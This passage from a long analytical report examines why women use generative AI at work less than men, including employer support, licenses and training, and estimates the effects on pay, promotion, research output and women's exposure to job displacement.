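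A more recent survey found almost no gender gap in daily AI use among Danes with the most encouragement. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 working Danes, conducted for Connected Women in AI, a group that campaigns for women's equal role in the technology. Among those whose managers actively encouraged AI use, 67% of women and 66% of men used it every day. Among those who got no encouragement, 60% of women and 64% of men never used it.

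This result is promising but imprecise. About a quarter of the youngest workers were actively encouraged, but only one in eighteen of the women aged 49 to 66 were. If about 150 people in the sample were actively encouraged, the margin of error on the gap in their daily use would be around 15 percentage points. Personal encouragement from a manager may have a stronger effect than a company policy, which could be another reason the two Danish surveys differ.

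Workplace bans were too rare in late 2024 to explain much of the gap. In the few Danish workplaces that had one, use was about a third of the usual rate, but the gender gap in percentage points was still about 80% of its usual size, so women were much further behind in relative terms. Among the Norwegian students asked to imagine a ban, the gap widened in percentage points as well as in relative terms.

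### Did employers narrow the Danish gap?

Between the two Danish surveys, use of ChatGPT for work rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, and the gender gap within occupations fell from 15.9 to 12.3 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard think growing employer support may explain much of this, since employers introduced most of that support in the year between the surveys.

A rough calculation suggests that growing employer encouragement could account for most of the fall in the gap since 2023. By late 2024, employers were encouraging 43% of workers to use chatbots, and the gap among these workers was 6.9 points smaller than among other workers. If no employer encouraged chatbots in 2023, the growth in encouragement would lower the average gap by about 3 points (0.43 × 6.9), compared with an actual fall of 3.6 points.

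The match does not prove that encouragement narrowed the gap, because the 6.9-point difference might have other causes. Women also had another year to hear about ChatGPT from friends and colleagues, so the gap might have narrowed anyway. It would help to check whether the gap narrowed earlier in workplaces that began encouraging AI in 2024 than in workplaces that began later.

### Do women get less support?

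In three surveys from 2026, women reported less support than men. The largest is the Shorenstein Center's American survey, in which employed women were less likely than employed men to report access to AI training, mentorship and encouragement at work. Both men and women who had this support used AI more, felt more confident with it and saw more value in it.

In a March 2026 Lean In poll of 1,015 American adults, 37% of men and 30% of women said their managers encouraged them to use AI. If about six in ten respondents had jobs, the margin of error on that 7-point difference would be around 7.5 points, so chance could explain it. The much larger Shorenstein survey found a difference in the same direction, which makes this result more believable.

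In the same poll, 23% of men who had used AI at work had been praised for it, compared with 18% of women. Men's heavier use could explain part of the gap, since about 42% of the male users and 37% of the female users were heavy users. If praise were proportional to heavy use, about 20% of the female users would have been praised, which would account for roughly 3 of the 5 points. The rest could be due to bias, chance or differences in what men and women used AI for.

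Ipsos asked Danes about several kinds of support. These are the shares of men and women in each age group who did not have them:

| Missing support | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 31–48 | Men 31–48 | Women 49–66 | Men 49–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools from the employer | 42% | 37% | 49% | 43% | 54% | 52% |
| Clear expectations about AI | 42% | 37% | 56% | 49% | 61% | 57% |
| Follow-up on AI use and skills | 35% | 27% | 54% | 49% | 66% | 63% |
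| A say in decisions about AI | 40% | 36% | 62% | 56% | 72% | 63% |

Women were worse off in all 12 comparisons, though by less than 10 points each time. With about 165 people in each group, the margin of error on any one comparison is around 10 points. The consistent direction is more convincing than the individual differences, but the 12 comparisons are not independent because the same people answered all four questions.

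Age made a bigger difference than sex. Men aged 49 to 66 were more than twice as likely as men aged 18 to 30 to have no follow-up on their AI skills. Older workers were also more likely to get no encouragement from their managers. About one in five of the youngest workers of either sex got none, compared with 35% of women and 27% of men in the middle group, and 50% of women and 45% of men in the oldest.

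Employer support differs more between countries than between men and women. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 42% of American employees had both encouragement and AI tools from their employer, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

### How much of the gap unequal support could explain

The American figures suggest that unequal encouragement could account for up to about half of the gap in use. In the seven-country survey, encouragement alone was associated with a 37-point difference in use (47% compared with 10%). If encouragement caused all of that difference, the 7-point difference in encouragement in Lean In's poll would create a 2.6-point gap in use (0.07 × 37), about half of Pew's 5-point gap among employed Americans. The true contribution is likely to be smaller, because some of the 37 points probably reflects which employers give encouragement and which workers receive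 it.

The Danish figures suggest that encouragement plays a smaller role. Averaged over the three age groups, women were about 4 points more likely than men to get no encouragement from a manager. Only 4% of workers without encouragement used AI daily, while the rate among other workers must have been about 31%. Multiplying these two differences suggests that unequal encouragement would produce a gap of about 1 point in daily use, but the gap was 8 points (26% of men and 18% of women). Women who are encouraged may also get weaker encouragement than men, which would add to the 1 point.

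Comparing similar workers gives the clearest sign that other causes matter more than employer encouragement. In the late 2024 survey, Humlum and Vestergaard compared men and women in the same occupation and accounted for whether they said their employers encouraged AI. Women were still 10.6 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot for work. Unequal encouragement can't explain this gap unless managers apply the same policy differently to men and women.

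### Less support in the same job, or jobs with less support?

Women could report less support because managers overlook them or because they work where support is scarce. A receptionist might get no AI license because her manager gave the available ones to two male colleagues, or because nobody at her company thinks receptionists need one. The American and Ipsos results cover employed men and women in general, so they don't separate these explanations.

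Support varies between occupations. In Denmark, company chatbots, encouragement and training were common in marketing and journalism but less common in teaching, which employs many women. Private companies were also about 4 percentage points more likely than public employers to encourage AI use in the same occupation. Women more often work in the public sector, but even if half of women and only a fifth of men had public employers, this would lower women's rate of encouragement by only about 1 point relative to men's.

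The age pattern is harder to explain by occupation alone. Young Danish women and men were about equally likely to have encouragement from a manager, but women in the middle age group were 8 percentage points more likely than men to have none, a difference within the margin of error. If it is real, perhaps men move into senior jobs that attract more support, or managers stop thinking of some women as people who will use new tools. Employers could check for a gap among their own staff by comparing the licenses, courses and encouragement that men and women on the same team receive.

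### Licenses and permission

Giving every worker a license would remove one probably significant source of inequality. When workers have to find their own tools, men are much more likely to do so. Among Danes aged 18 to 30, 63% of men and 46% of women had obtained access to AI themselves, according to Ipsos. The shares of men and women who lacked tools from their employer differed by only 5 points. A company that waits for staff to request licenses will probably end up with a higher share of male users than one that gives them to everyone.

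Equal access alone won't close the gender gap. Women used AI less than men in the Kenyan experiments and at the technology company that gave every engineer the same coding assistant.

In a trial by Dillon and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, randomly chosen workers were offered Microsoft Copilot, and the share who took it up depended heavily on their employer. This is a comparison of companies rather than of men and women, but it suggests that a license achieves little in a workplace where nothing else supports its use.

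Employers can easily give explicit permission, and the Norwegian classroom experiment suggests that it could help. In the Danish survey, 13% of workers said their employer had no policy and 18% didn't know whether it had one. A short statement of which tools these workers may use and which data they must not enter could remove some of their doubt. But the experiment compared permission with a ban, so the effect could be smaller where there is no policy or workers don't know whether there is one.

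### Why training may not be enough

The Prosperity Project, a Canadian organization that works to advance women in the economy, found that training raises men's use of AI but has no measurable effect on women's (Wilson, 2026, *AI training alone won't close gender gap in workplace adoption*). The organization argues that training alone won't close the gap. Its executive director, Julie Savard-Shaw, says women also need to feel safe using AI at work, because employers judge them more harshly for it.

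That finding conflicts with the Danish result that the gender gap was smallest among workers who had taken training. Neither result is conclusive, because the study that found no measurable effect may have been too small to detect one, and the Danish women who took a course may have been unusually interested in AI. The claim that women are judged more harshly is also uncertain, since the twofold penalty for women in the code-rating experiment could be due to chance.

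Training alone may not be enough, because it can teach someone how to use a tool but doesn't give her a license for it, permission to use it or free time.

In the Ipsos survey, 28% of workers chose more time to learn and experiment as the one change that would most help them use AI, and 23% chose concrete examples for their role. Better access to tools came third, at 16%, and only 11% chose clearer expectations from management. The share choosing examples rose from 15% among the youngest women to 28% among the oldest, who were also the group most likely to say that AI wasn't relevant to their tasks. A general course on writing prompts would do little for an experienced payroll clerk who can't see what AI has to do with payroll, but working through last month's payroll queries with her might help.

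Time to learn AI has to be part of the working day if it is to reach men and women equally. *When AI Met Gender*, by Seo and Chung, argues that unpaid care leaves women less time to learn new skills, including how to use AI. A company that expects staff to practice in the evening therefore favors people without children or elderly parents to look after. The argument is plausible, but a survey in which workers ask for more time can't show how much they would use AI if they had it.

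### Recognition, and how to test a remedy

Managers could also give women more credit for good work done with AI. This might encourage women who fear a social penalty to use it, and it would help the women who already do, even if no others started. But managers should reward results rather than frequency of use. Men tend to use the tools more often, so a prize for the most active users would go mainly to them. It would also encourage people to use AI for tasks they could do better without it.

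For a single company, I would give everyone an AI license and clear permission to use it, ask managers to encourage its use in every team, and set aside working hours for practice on real tasks. In Denmark, use was highest where employers combined a company chatbot, training and encouragement. Users whose employers encouraged AI were also more likely to report that it saved time and improved their work, which makes it less likely that encouragement merely pushes people to use a tool that doesn't help them. If the Danish association were entirely causal, encouragement by every employer would narrow the gap in any use within these occupations to about 5 points. The gap in daily use would need separate attention.

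Companies could test whether support changes the gap between men's and women's use of generative AI as they introduce the tools. A company that can't support every team at once could randomly choose which teams go first, then use its software records to compare how the gap changes in those teams and in the teams still waiting. It could also give licenses to all teams but practice time to only half of them, to measure the effect of practice time.

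Such a trial would have to be large. If about 40% of workers use AI, detecting a 5-point change in the gender gap would take roughly 12,000 people, half of them in teams still waiting for support. It would take more if teammates tend to behave alike. Few companies are big enough, but several could run the same trial and pool their results. A smaller trial could still show whether support raises women's use, because that takes far fewer people than showing that it raises women's use more than men's.

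## Whether using AI less lowers pay and slows promotion

Using generative AI less costs women money only if using it raises pay, and so far little evidence suggests that it does. In Denmark, chatbot users' pay rose no faster than that of similar non-users in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Even if AI use raised pay by 10%, a 5-percentage-point gap in use would widen the gender pay gap by only about half a percentage point. The effect could be larger if AI helps people win promotions, because a small advantage can decide who gets one, and the winner keeps the higher pay for years.

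### The basic calculation

Suppose 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women use AI at work, about the American rates in early 2026, and that using it raises a worker's pay by 10%. AI then raises men's average pay by 4% (0.40 × 10) and women's by 3.5% (0.35 × 10). The direct effect on the pay gap is the difference, 0.5% of average pay. In general:

*effect on the pay gap = gap in use × return to AI use*

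For someone who earns $60,000, 0.5% is $300 a year. This would add little to the pay gap in many rich countries, where men earn over 10% more than women on average. But 0.5% is an average that includes women who already use AI and lose nothing. A woman on the same salary who would have gained the full 10% misses out on $6,000 a year.

The effect on the pay gap depends equally on the pay return to using AI and the size of the gap in use. With a return of 2%, the 5-point gap in use adds 0.1 percentage points to the pay gap. With a return of 10% and a 12-point gap in use, similar to the one within exposed Danish occupations in late 2024, it adds 1.2 points.

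### What could make the effect larger

The basic calculation ignores how often people use AI. Suppose that daily use raises pay by 20% and occasional use by 4%:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 15% | 10% |
| Occasional users | 25% | 25% |
| Average rise in pay | 4% | 3% |

Men are still 5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI at all, and male users still gain 10% on average. But the effect on the pay gap doubles to 1%, because all the extra male users are daily users.

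The effect also grows if men's lead in AI use is widest in well-paid jobs where AI helps most. In Europe in 2024, the gap in use was 7.5 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 2 points on average in the others. Suppose workers in the most exposed fifth earn 1.5 times the average wage and gain 20% from using AI, while other users gain 5%. The most exposed jobs then account for 30% of all pay and add 0.45% to the pay gap (0.30 × 7.5 × 0.20). The other jobs add 0.07%, for a total of 0.52%. Multiplying the average gap in use (3.1 points) by the average return (8%) would give only 0.25%, about half that total.

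These two corrections overlap, since most daily users probably work in exposed jobs, so it would be wrong to double the estimate twice.

If AI makes a whole occupation more productive, employers might raise pay for everyone in it, including people who don't use the tools. Swedish women are overrepresented in the occupations that AI is likely to affect most, according to *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, so women could gain more than men even while using AI less. They could also lose more if AI reduces demand for those occupations.

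### A gap that lasts and a gap that closes

If people get better at using AI with practice, an early lead could be worth more each year. In the following example, 40% of men use AI from the first year, compared with 35% of women. Each year of practice adds 2 percentage points to a user's pay premium, up to 10%. Women's rate of use stays at 35% in one version of the example and rises by one percentage point a year in the other, until it matches men's in year 6.

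| Year | Effect on pay gap if the gap in use stays at 5 points | Gap in use if women catch up | Effect on pay gap if women catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 5 points | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 3 points | 0.24% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 1 point | 0.30% |
| 6 | 0.50% | 0 | 0.20% |
| 8 | 0.50% | 0 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0 | 0 |

If women catch up, the effect on their pay is largest in year 5, even though the gap in use has almost closed by then, because women who started late have had less practice. The effect disappears by year 10. Over the ten years, women lose an average of 4% of one year's pay if the gap is permanent and 1.5% if it closes.

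How long lower AI use affects pay depends heavily on whether practice gives workers a lasting advantage. Chatbots have become easier to use, and a worker who learned prompting tricks in 2023 may no longer need them with a newer model. If a beginner can match an experienced user within months, the effect on pay would end soon after the gap in use closed. It would last longer if early users had already used their head start to get better jobs.

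### What Danish pay records show

The best evidence on how AI use affects pay comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked their late-2024 survey of workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official monthly records of earnings and hours. In a simple comparison, chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI use earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more than that same group.

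But these workers already earned more before chatbots existed. So did the ChatGPT users in Humlum and Vestergaard's first survey, even though they had less experience. Higher earners may have jobs that suit AI better, or they may be quicker to try new tools.

To remove these earlier differences, the researchers compared how each group's pay changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. If users earned 9% more than non-users both before and after the release, the estimated effect of AI is zero. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without AI. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before the release, and the main estimates adjust for that.

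By December 2024, chatbot use had made no detectable difference to earnings, hours or hourly wages. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. There was also no detectable effect among people who used chatbots every day, who had started within a year of ChatGPT's release, or who said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

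The researchers found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations are less precise. Rigid pay scales can't easily explain this, because the occupations include software developers and marketing professionals, who have much more room to negotiate individually than Danish teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements.

If using AI raises pay by at most 2%, a gap in use of about 12 points between men and women would add at most 0.25 percentage points to the pay gap within these occupations. But the main estimates combine men and women, so they don't show whether AI use raised men's pay more than women's.

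The Danish data also end in 2024, and the models available in late 2026 can do far more. Employers may take several years to adjust pay. Comparing users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both groups equally, though Humlum and Vestergaard give good reasons to think any such change was small. For instance, 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings.

### Workers who changed occupation

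Danish chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, users' hours in their newest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to those of non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, partly because the switchers moved into better-paid occupations.

The 12-point difference compares people who changed occupation with everyone else, and people often change jobs to earn more, so it doesn't measure how much using AI raises pay. It is also unclear whether the chatbot use or the job change came first. A chatbot might help someone get a job in IT support, or someone new to IT support might turn to a chatbot because the work is unfamiliar. The researchers find the first explanation plausible because chatbot users hadn't been changing occupation more often than other people before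 ChatGPT.

Even if AI caused the extra moves and all of the extra growth, it would raise users' average earnings by only about 0.5% (0.04 × 12), which is too little for the main analysis to detect. But if men use AI more, they might benefit more from these moves over time, and a change of occupation can affect pay for the rest of a career.

### Time saved and who benefits from it

Workers report larger benefits in time than in pay. In the 2026 survey by Bick and colleagues, workers reported saving 2.3% of all work time in the United States and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the six European countries. These averages count non-users as saving nothing. Since 43% of American workers used AI, the average American user saved roughly 5% of their time, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average savings of 3% in Denmark.

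If employers paid workers for all the time they saved, an American user would earn about 5% more, and a 5-point gap in use would add 0.27% to the pay gap. Based on the Danish pay records, employers appear to pay for much less of that time. Among Danish users, 85% spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks for the same employer, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

Several things could explain why pay hasn't risen with AI use. Employers may not know who uses AI, or may credit the gain to the license and training they provided. Workers may overestimate how much time they save. They may also be content with the same pay because AI makes their work easier. If so, a gender gap in use could leave women with more tedious work than men without affecting their pay.

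Gains appear much larger in data for whole industries, but AI probably did not cause most of them. In the United States, Bick and colleagues found that industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. If each user saves about 5% of their time, 10 more users per hundred workers should raise productivity by only about 0.5%. One possible explanation is that growing industries adopt new technology sooner. Bick and colleagues warn against reading the association as causal.

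### Job adverts and interviews

The figure from job adverts is much higher than the one from the Danish records. When employers ask for AI skills in an advert, they offer about 20% more pay than in comparable adverts, according to research cited in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026). This doesn't mean an office worker who starts using ChatGPT can expect a 20% raise.

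Companies that ask for AI skills may pay more for every job. If they pay 15% more than other companies regardless of the skills required, the premium for AI skills falls from 20% to about 4%. Workers with these skills may also be more ambitious or have other valuable abilities. And "AI skills" can mean building machine-learning systems, which takes far more training than using a chatbot.

To separate the effect of AI skills from these other differences, Stephany and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of made-up CVs for a software engineer, an office assistant or a graphic designer, and chose which candidate to invite for an interview. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV listed AI skills and whether the candidate had a certificate for them.

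AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was largest for software engineers and smallest for graphic designers, for whom recruiters were much more skeptical of AI. Claiming the skills without a certificate helped almost as much as having one, except for some disadvantaged candidates, such as office assistants with less education. Older applicants also gained a lot. An office assistant of about 60 without AI skills had a 35% chance of being chosen over a candidate of about 32, but a certificate raised that chance to about 50%.

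The recruiters preferred women to men overall, and the value of AI skills didn't seem to depend on the candidate's gender. Women would therefore lose interviews if they listed AI skills less often than men, but a small gap would have little effect. If 5 percentage points more men than women list the skills, and listing them raises the chance of an interview by 12 points, men's average chance rises by 0.6 points more than women's.

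Because recruiters mostly accepted unproven claims of AI skills, differences in what people list on their CVs could matter more than differences in how they use AI. A woman who uses AI every week but doesn't think of herself as skilled might leave it off her CV, while a man with the same experience might include it. The advantage is also relative, since each recruiter had to reject one of two candidates and neither would have gained if both had listed AI skills.

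This is good evidence that AI skills can attract a recruiter's attention, but the experiment didn't measure job offers or pay. The recruiters were also choosing between made-up CVs, so their choices had no consequences for them. The researchers received funding from a Microsoft institute, which has an interest in the value of AI skills, though random assignment limits how much that could affect the results.

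### How Norwegian managers rated men and women

In a different experiment, AI skills helped women but not men. In June 2024, Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate fictional graduates of the business school whose students the researchers had also surveyed. Each manager scored two candidates from 0 (average) to 12 (exceptional). Some profiles listed expertise in generative AI, and others listed Microsoft Office instead.

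For women with top grades, AI skills raised the average score by 0.48 points, or 7.6%, about three quarters as much as having an A instead of a B in a core course. For men with top grades, the gain was 0.06 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two gains is about as large as its margin of error, so the evidence that women benefit from AI skills is much stronger than the evidence that they benefit more than men.

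The researchers suggest that managers learn more from AI skills about a woman than about a man because they expect fewer women to have them. The gain for women was 0.88 points among managers who knew that male students used AI more, compared with 0.26 points among the rest. This difference fits the explanation, but managers who knew about the gap may also have known more about AI in general and valued it more.

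If managers give men no credit for AI skills, men's greater use of AI wouldn't put them ahead in hiring. Women with top grades and no AI skills scored the same as equally qualified men, and well above men with average grades who had AI skills. These women would miss a chance to stand out, but they wouldn't start at a disadvantage.

The Norwegian result differs from that of Zehra Chatoo's test, in which reviewers distrusted "Emily" more than "James" when AI had helped with their CVs. Chatoo told Fortune that people question men's effort but women's integrity. Both results can hold, because an employer can value skill with AI and still be suspicious of its use in a job application. The Norwegian managers were judging AI as a skill, whereas Chatoo's reviewers were judging a document that the candidate hadn't written alone.

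Managers' opinions give more support than the Danish records do to the idea that AI skills raise pay. About 41% agreed that AI skills can help a graduate earn more in their first job, and 19% disagreed. These are expectations about new hires, whose salaries a company has to set from scratch. New hires may find it easier to get paid for AI skills than existing employees who start using a chatbot.

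### When a small lead decides a promotion

Promotions can turn a small difference in output into a large difference in pay, because when two people compete for one position, the one who is slightly ahead gets the whole raise.

The Norwegian managers also took part in an experiment on this. Each read about two employees who had completed the same task equally well, one in eight days and the other in six, and chose one for a career development track. Some managers learned that the faster employee had used generative AI and the slower one hadn't. The others learned only how long each had taken. The shares who chose the faster employee follow from the researchers' published estimates:

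| Faster employee | AI use not mentioned | AI use mentioned | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 81% | 56% | 25 |
| Man | 67% | 56% | 11 |

The penalty from learning about AI use was 14 points larger for women than for men, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) listed the comparison of men and women in *Pre-Analysis-Plan* as one they intended to make, which makes the result somewhat more convincing than a difference noticed after the fact. However, the plan is dated 10 June, more than a week after the survey began, so it offers less protection than a plan written before the first answers came in.

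Managers were more likely to choose a fast woman than a fast man when they didn't know about the AI, and equally likely to choose either when they did, so a simple preference for men doesn't explain their choices. Perhaps they saw unusual speed in a woman as a sign of unusual ability unless they knew AI could explain it. By contrast, in the code-rating experiment at a technology company, women who used AI received lower ratings than men who used it.

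The first column shows only that managers reward speed. The second is more informative about AI, and the faster employee's advantage there was small, since 50% would mean managers had no preference. But the researchers report that mentioning AI made little difference among managers whose own companies encouraged its use. Workers who use AI openly may therefore do better in such companies.

These results give an estimate of how much a gap in use might affect promotion. Suppose a man and a woman of equal ability compete for each post, and 40% of the men and 35% of the women use AI. Only the man uses it in 26% of the contests (0.40 × 0.65), and only the woman does in 21% (0.35 × 0.60). If the sole user wins 74% of the time, which was the average in the experiment when managers didn't know about the AI, men win 51.2% of all contests. If managers know about it and the sole user wins 56% of the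 time, men win 50.3%.

A man's small advantage from a 51.2% chance of winning each promotion compounds over a career. If reaching the top takes three promotions in a row, each with the same 5-point gap in use, a man has a 13.4% chance of getting there and a woman has an 11.6% chance, which makes her 13% less likely to reach it. If each promotion raises pay by 20%, the first contest alone adds about 0.5% to the pay gap. This addition is as large as the one the basic calculation gives with a 10% return, and it remains after the gap in use has closed.

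This example probably exaggerates the effect because it assumes that AI always makes people a quarter faster and that a manager has no other information about the candidates. But managers often know candidates well and care about their judgment, their reliability and how the candidates treat colleagues. Some competitions are also between two men or two women, which reduces the effect on the gender gap.

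Neither the Norwegian nor the Danish study measures actual promotions by gender and AI use. The Danish records offer an indirect check, because a promotion with a raise would appear as higher earnings. If AI users had been getting many more promotions by the end of 2024, their earnings should have grown faster than those of similar non-users, and they didn't. But promotions are infrequent, and two years may be too short to see the effect.

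Large employers could measure whether AI users are promoted more often by linking records of who uses the software to later promotions. If 10% of staff are promoted each year, comparing about 3,800 users with 3,800 similar non-users could reliably detect a 2-percentage-point advantage in the users' promotion rate. Testing whether that advantage differs between men and women would take roughly four times as many people.

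### Researchers' output after ChatGPT

Academia is a useful place to look for early effects because publications matter greatly for promotion and are easy to count. *Gender Disparities in the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Tang et al., 2025) compared the number of preprints by male and female researchers before and after ChatGPT's release. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before peer review, so they show changes in output sooner than journal articles do.

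After ChatGPT came out, men's output rose 6.4% more than women's. For example, if women went from 100 papers to 110, men would have gone from 100 to 117. This is another difference-in-differences estimate, but it compares men with women instead of users with non-users. It shows that the gap in output grew, but not that ChatGPT was the reason. In a separate survey, men reported using the tools more often and gaining more efficiency from them, which supports the researchers' explanation.

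The difference seems too large to come only from more men than women using AI. If the gap in use was 15 percentage points, using AI would have to raise a researcher's output by 43% (6.4 ÷ 0.15), which seems unlikely on average for 2023. Men would also need to have used AI much more heavily than women or gained much more from each hour of use, unless something else contributed to the difference.

Men's output could have risen faster even if nobody had used a chatbot for writing, because the boom in AI research after ChatGPT gave computer scientists more to write about, and most computer scientists are men. Comparing men and women within narrow fields would help to rule this out. Men and women may also differ in where they live and in their first language. A chatbot that polishes English helps a researcher in Beijing more than one in Boston, and this would affect the gender gap if the proportion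 of women varies between countries.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. School closures probably cut mothers' research time more than fathers', and papers can take years to finish, so projects that women couldn't start in 2020 or 2021 could have been missing from the 2023 figures. But women's return to normal working hours might also have raised their output at about the time ChatGPT appeared, which would make the 6.4% too low. Similar trends for men and women before the release would make the comparison more credible, but wouldn't rule out another change that began at the same time.

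More preprints don't necessarily lead to more promotions. If men used AI to produce extra low-quality papers, hiring committees might learn to give less weight to the number of papers, but men would benefit until then.

### Would models trained on men's use serve women worse?

Otis and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which women use AI less, so AI companies collect less data about what women want and build models that suit women less well, which discourages women further. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* makes a similar argument about users' prompts and corrections. Both present this as a risk they have not measured.

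The cycle can only happen if men and women want noticeably different things from AI, which seems unlikely for many work tasks, such as finding an error in a spreadsheet. Where preferences differ, a company that adjusts its model to please the average user will favor the larger group. Suppose 60% of users are men who prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 40% are women who prefer gentler feedback. A model with a single style would please more people by being blunt. But a model that adapts to each user could satisfy both groups, and even 40% of a popular chatbot's users provide a great deal of data.

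User conversations are also only one source of training data. Companies train language models largely on existing text and pay people to judge the models' answers. Biases in that text could make a model work badly for women even if half of its users were women, and a company could correct those biases without gaining more female users. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* cites earlier research that linked bias in language technology to economic costs for women. That research makes the harm plausible, but it doesn't show that a shortage of female users caused it.

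The argument is weakest for ChatGPT, where women are now about half the users. It is more plausible for products with mostly male users, such as Claude in the American survey of early 2026, and perhaps for coding assistants. To test it, researchers could have men and women use several models for the same tasks and check whether women are less satisfied with models with fewer female users. They would also need to follow the models over time, because women may avoid tools that already suit them less.

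## Women's jobs and the risk of displacement by AI

Generative AI can affect women's work even if they don't use it themselves, such as when an automated phone system replaces a receptionist. Women hold most of the clerical jobs that researchers consider easiest to automate, and many people in those jobs would struggle to find new ones. In occupations exposed to AI, American women without degrees have fared worse than similar men since before the pandemic, but it isn't clear that AI is the reason.

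### What an exposure score measures

Most research on this risk starts with a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, use the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could cut to half the time, counting a task as half if the model would need extra software to do so. If an occupation has ten tasks, and a model could halve the time for four of them alone and for three more with extra software, the score is 55% ((4 + 0.5 × 3) / 10).

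A high score can mean more work or less. Suppose AI lets accountants prepare tax returns in half the time. If lower prices bring in twice as many clients, a firm needs as many accountants as before. If they bring in only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer accountants (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6). AI may also create new tasks for accountants, which a score based on their current tasks would not include.

Some researchers therefore add a score for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. This score is also a prediction. Brookings, an American research institute, points out that exposure measures disagree with one another. Exposure measures also go out of date. The one Manning and Aguirre use assumes models about as capable as GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 can do far more.

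### Jobs at the highest risk

The most widely quoted comparison of men's and women's risk comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency. According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), jobs at the highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment in high-income countries and about 3.5% of men's. Worldwide, the shares are 4.7% for women and 2.4% for men. The gap is probably wider in rich countries because more women there work in offices.

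These figures are shares of jobs in a risk category, not forecasts of job losses. ITPro's headline *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* gets this wrong, since the ILO expects AI to change most exposed jobs rather than eliminate them. Even in rich countries, about nine in ten employed women work outside the highest-risk category.

A later ILO brief gives a larger ratio. Disability Insider (2026) reports that 16% of female-dominated occupations fall into the highest exposure categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. But these are shares of occupations rather than workers, so an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million.

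The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, finds that men and women are about equally exposed to AI overall. The most exposed occupations in its analysis include chief executives, IT professionals, and science and engineering professionals, and women hold fewer than 35% of the jobs in each. This is consistent with the ILO's findings, because AI can be useful in much of a chief executive's work without being able to take over the job, while clerical workers are at greater risk of displacement.

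### Who could find another job

Losing a job does much less harm to someone who can quickly find another. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, therefore combine exposure with a score for "adaptive capacity", based on four traits of the people in each of 356 American occupations:

- **Savings:** their typical liquid wealth, which leaves out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt.
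- **Transferable skills:** how closely their skills match those that other occupations need, with more weight on occupations that are large or likely to grow.
- **Location:** how many jobs there are per square mile where they live.
- **Age:** the share who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

The researchers put the four traits on a common scale, average them with equal weight and rank the occupations. A score of 14 means that people in an occupation are, on average, better placed to adapt than only 14% of American workers. These are some of the results for highly exposed occupations:

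| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
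| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. About 5.2 million of them (86%) are women and 900,000 are men. If women are half of the workforce, about 7% of working women and 1% of working men are in this group.

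Sex is not a factor in the scores. The 86% comes from separate data on who holds these jobs. Mark Muro, one of the researchers, told CBS News (*AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*) that the result reflects what women do in the economy more than "what they are".

The size of the group depends heavily on the cut-off the researchers choose. The first three occupations in the table account for more than four fifths of the 6.1 million workers, while receptionists narrowly miss the cut-off. In another version of the paper, which covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million workers. Most of the difference could come from a single large occupation, such as office clerks, being included in one version but not the other. Women probably make up most of the smaller group too, since it also consists mainly of clerical workers, but their share may not be exactly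 86%.

The scores are also averages for whole occupations. A 30-year-old secretary in Chicago with good savings gets the same score as a 60-year-old secretary in a small town with none. The evidence behind the index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. If AI reduces the demand for secretaries, office clerks and payroll clerks all at once, the jobs that best match a secretary's skills may disappear too, leaving her with worse prospects than her score suggests.

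Women may also respond differently to job loss than men. Fortune reports that men in highly exposed jobs tend to move to other jobs, while women more often leave the labor market. Those women would no longer appear in unemployment figures or in comparisons of men's and women's pay.

### Men's and women's employment since 2017

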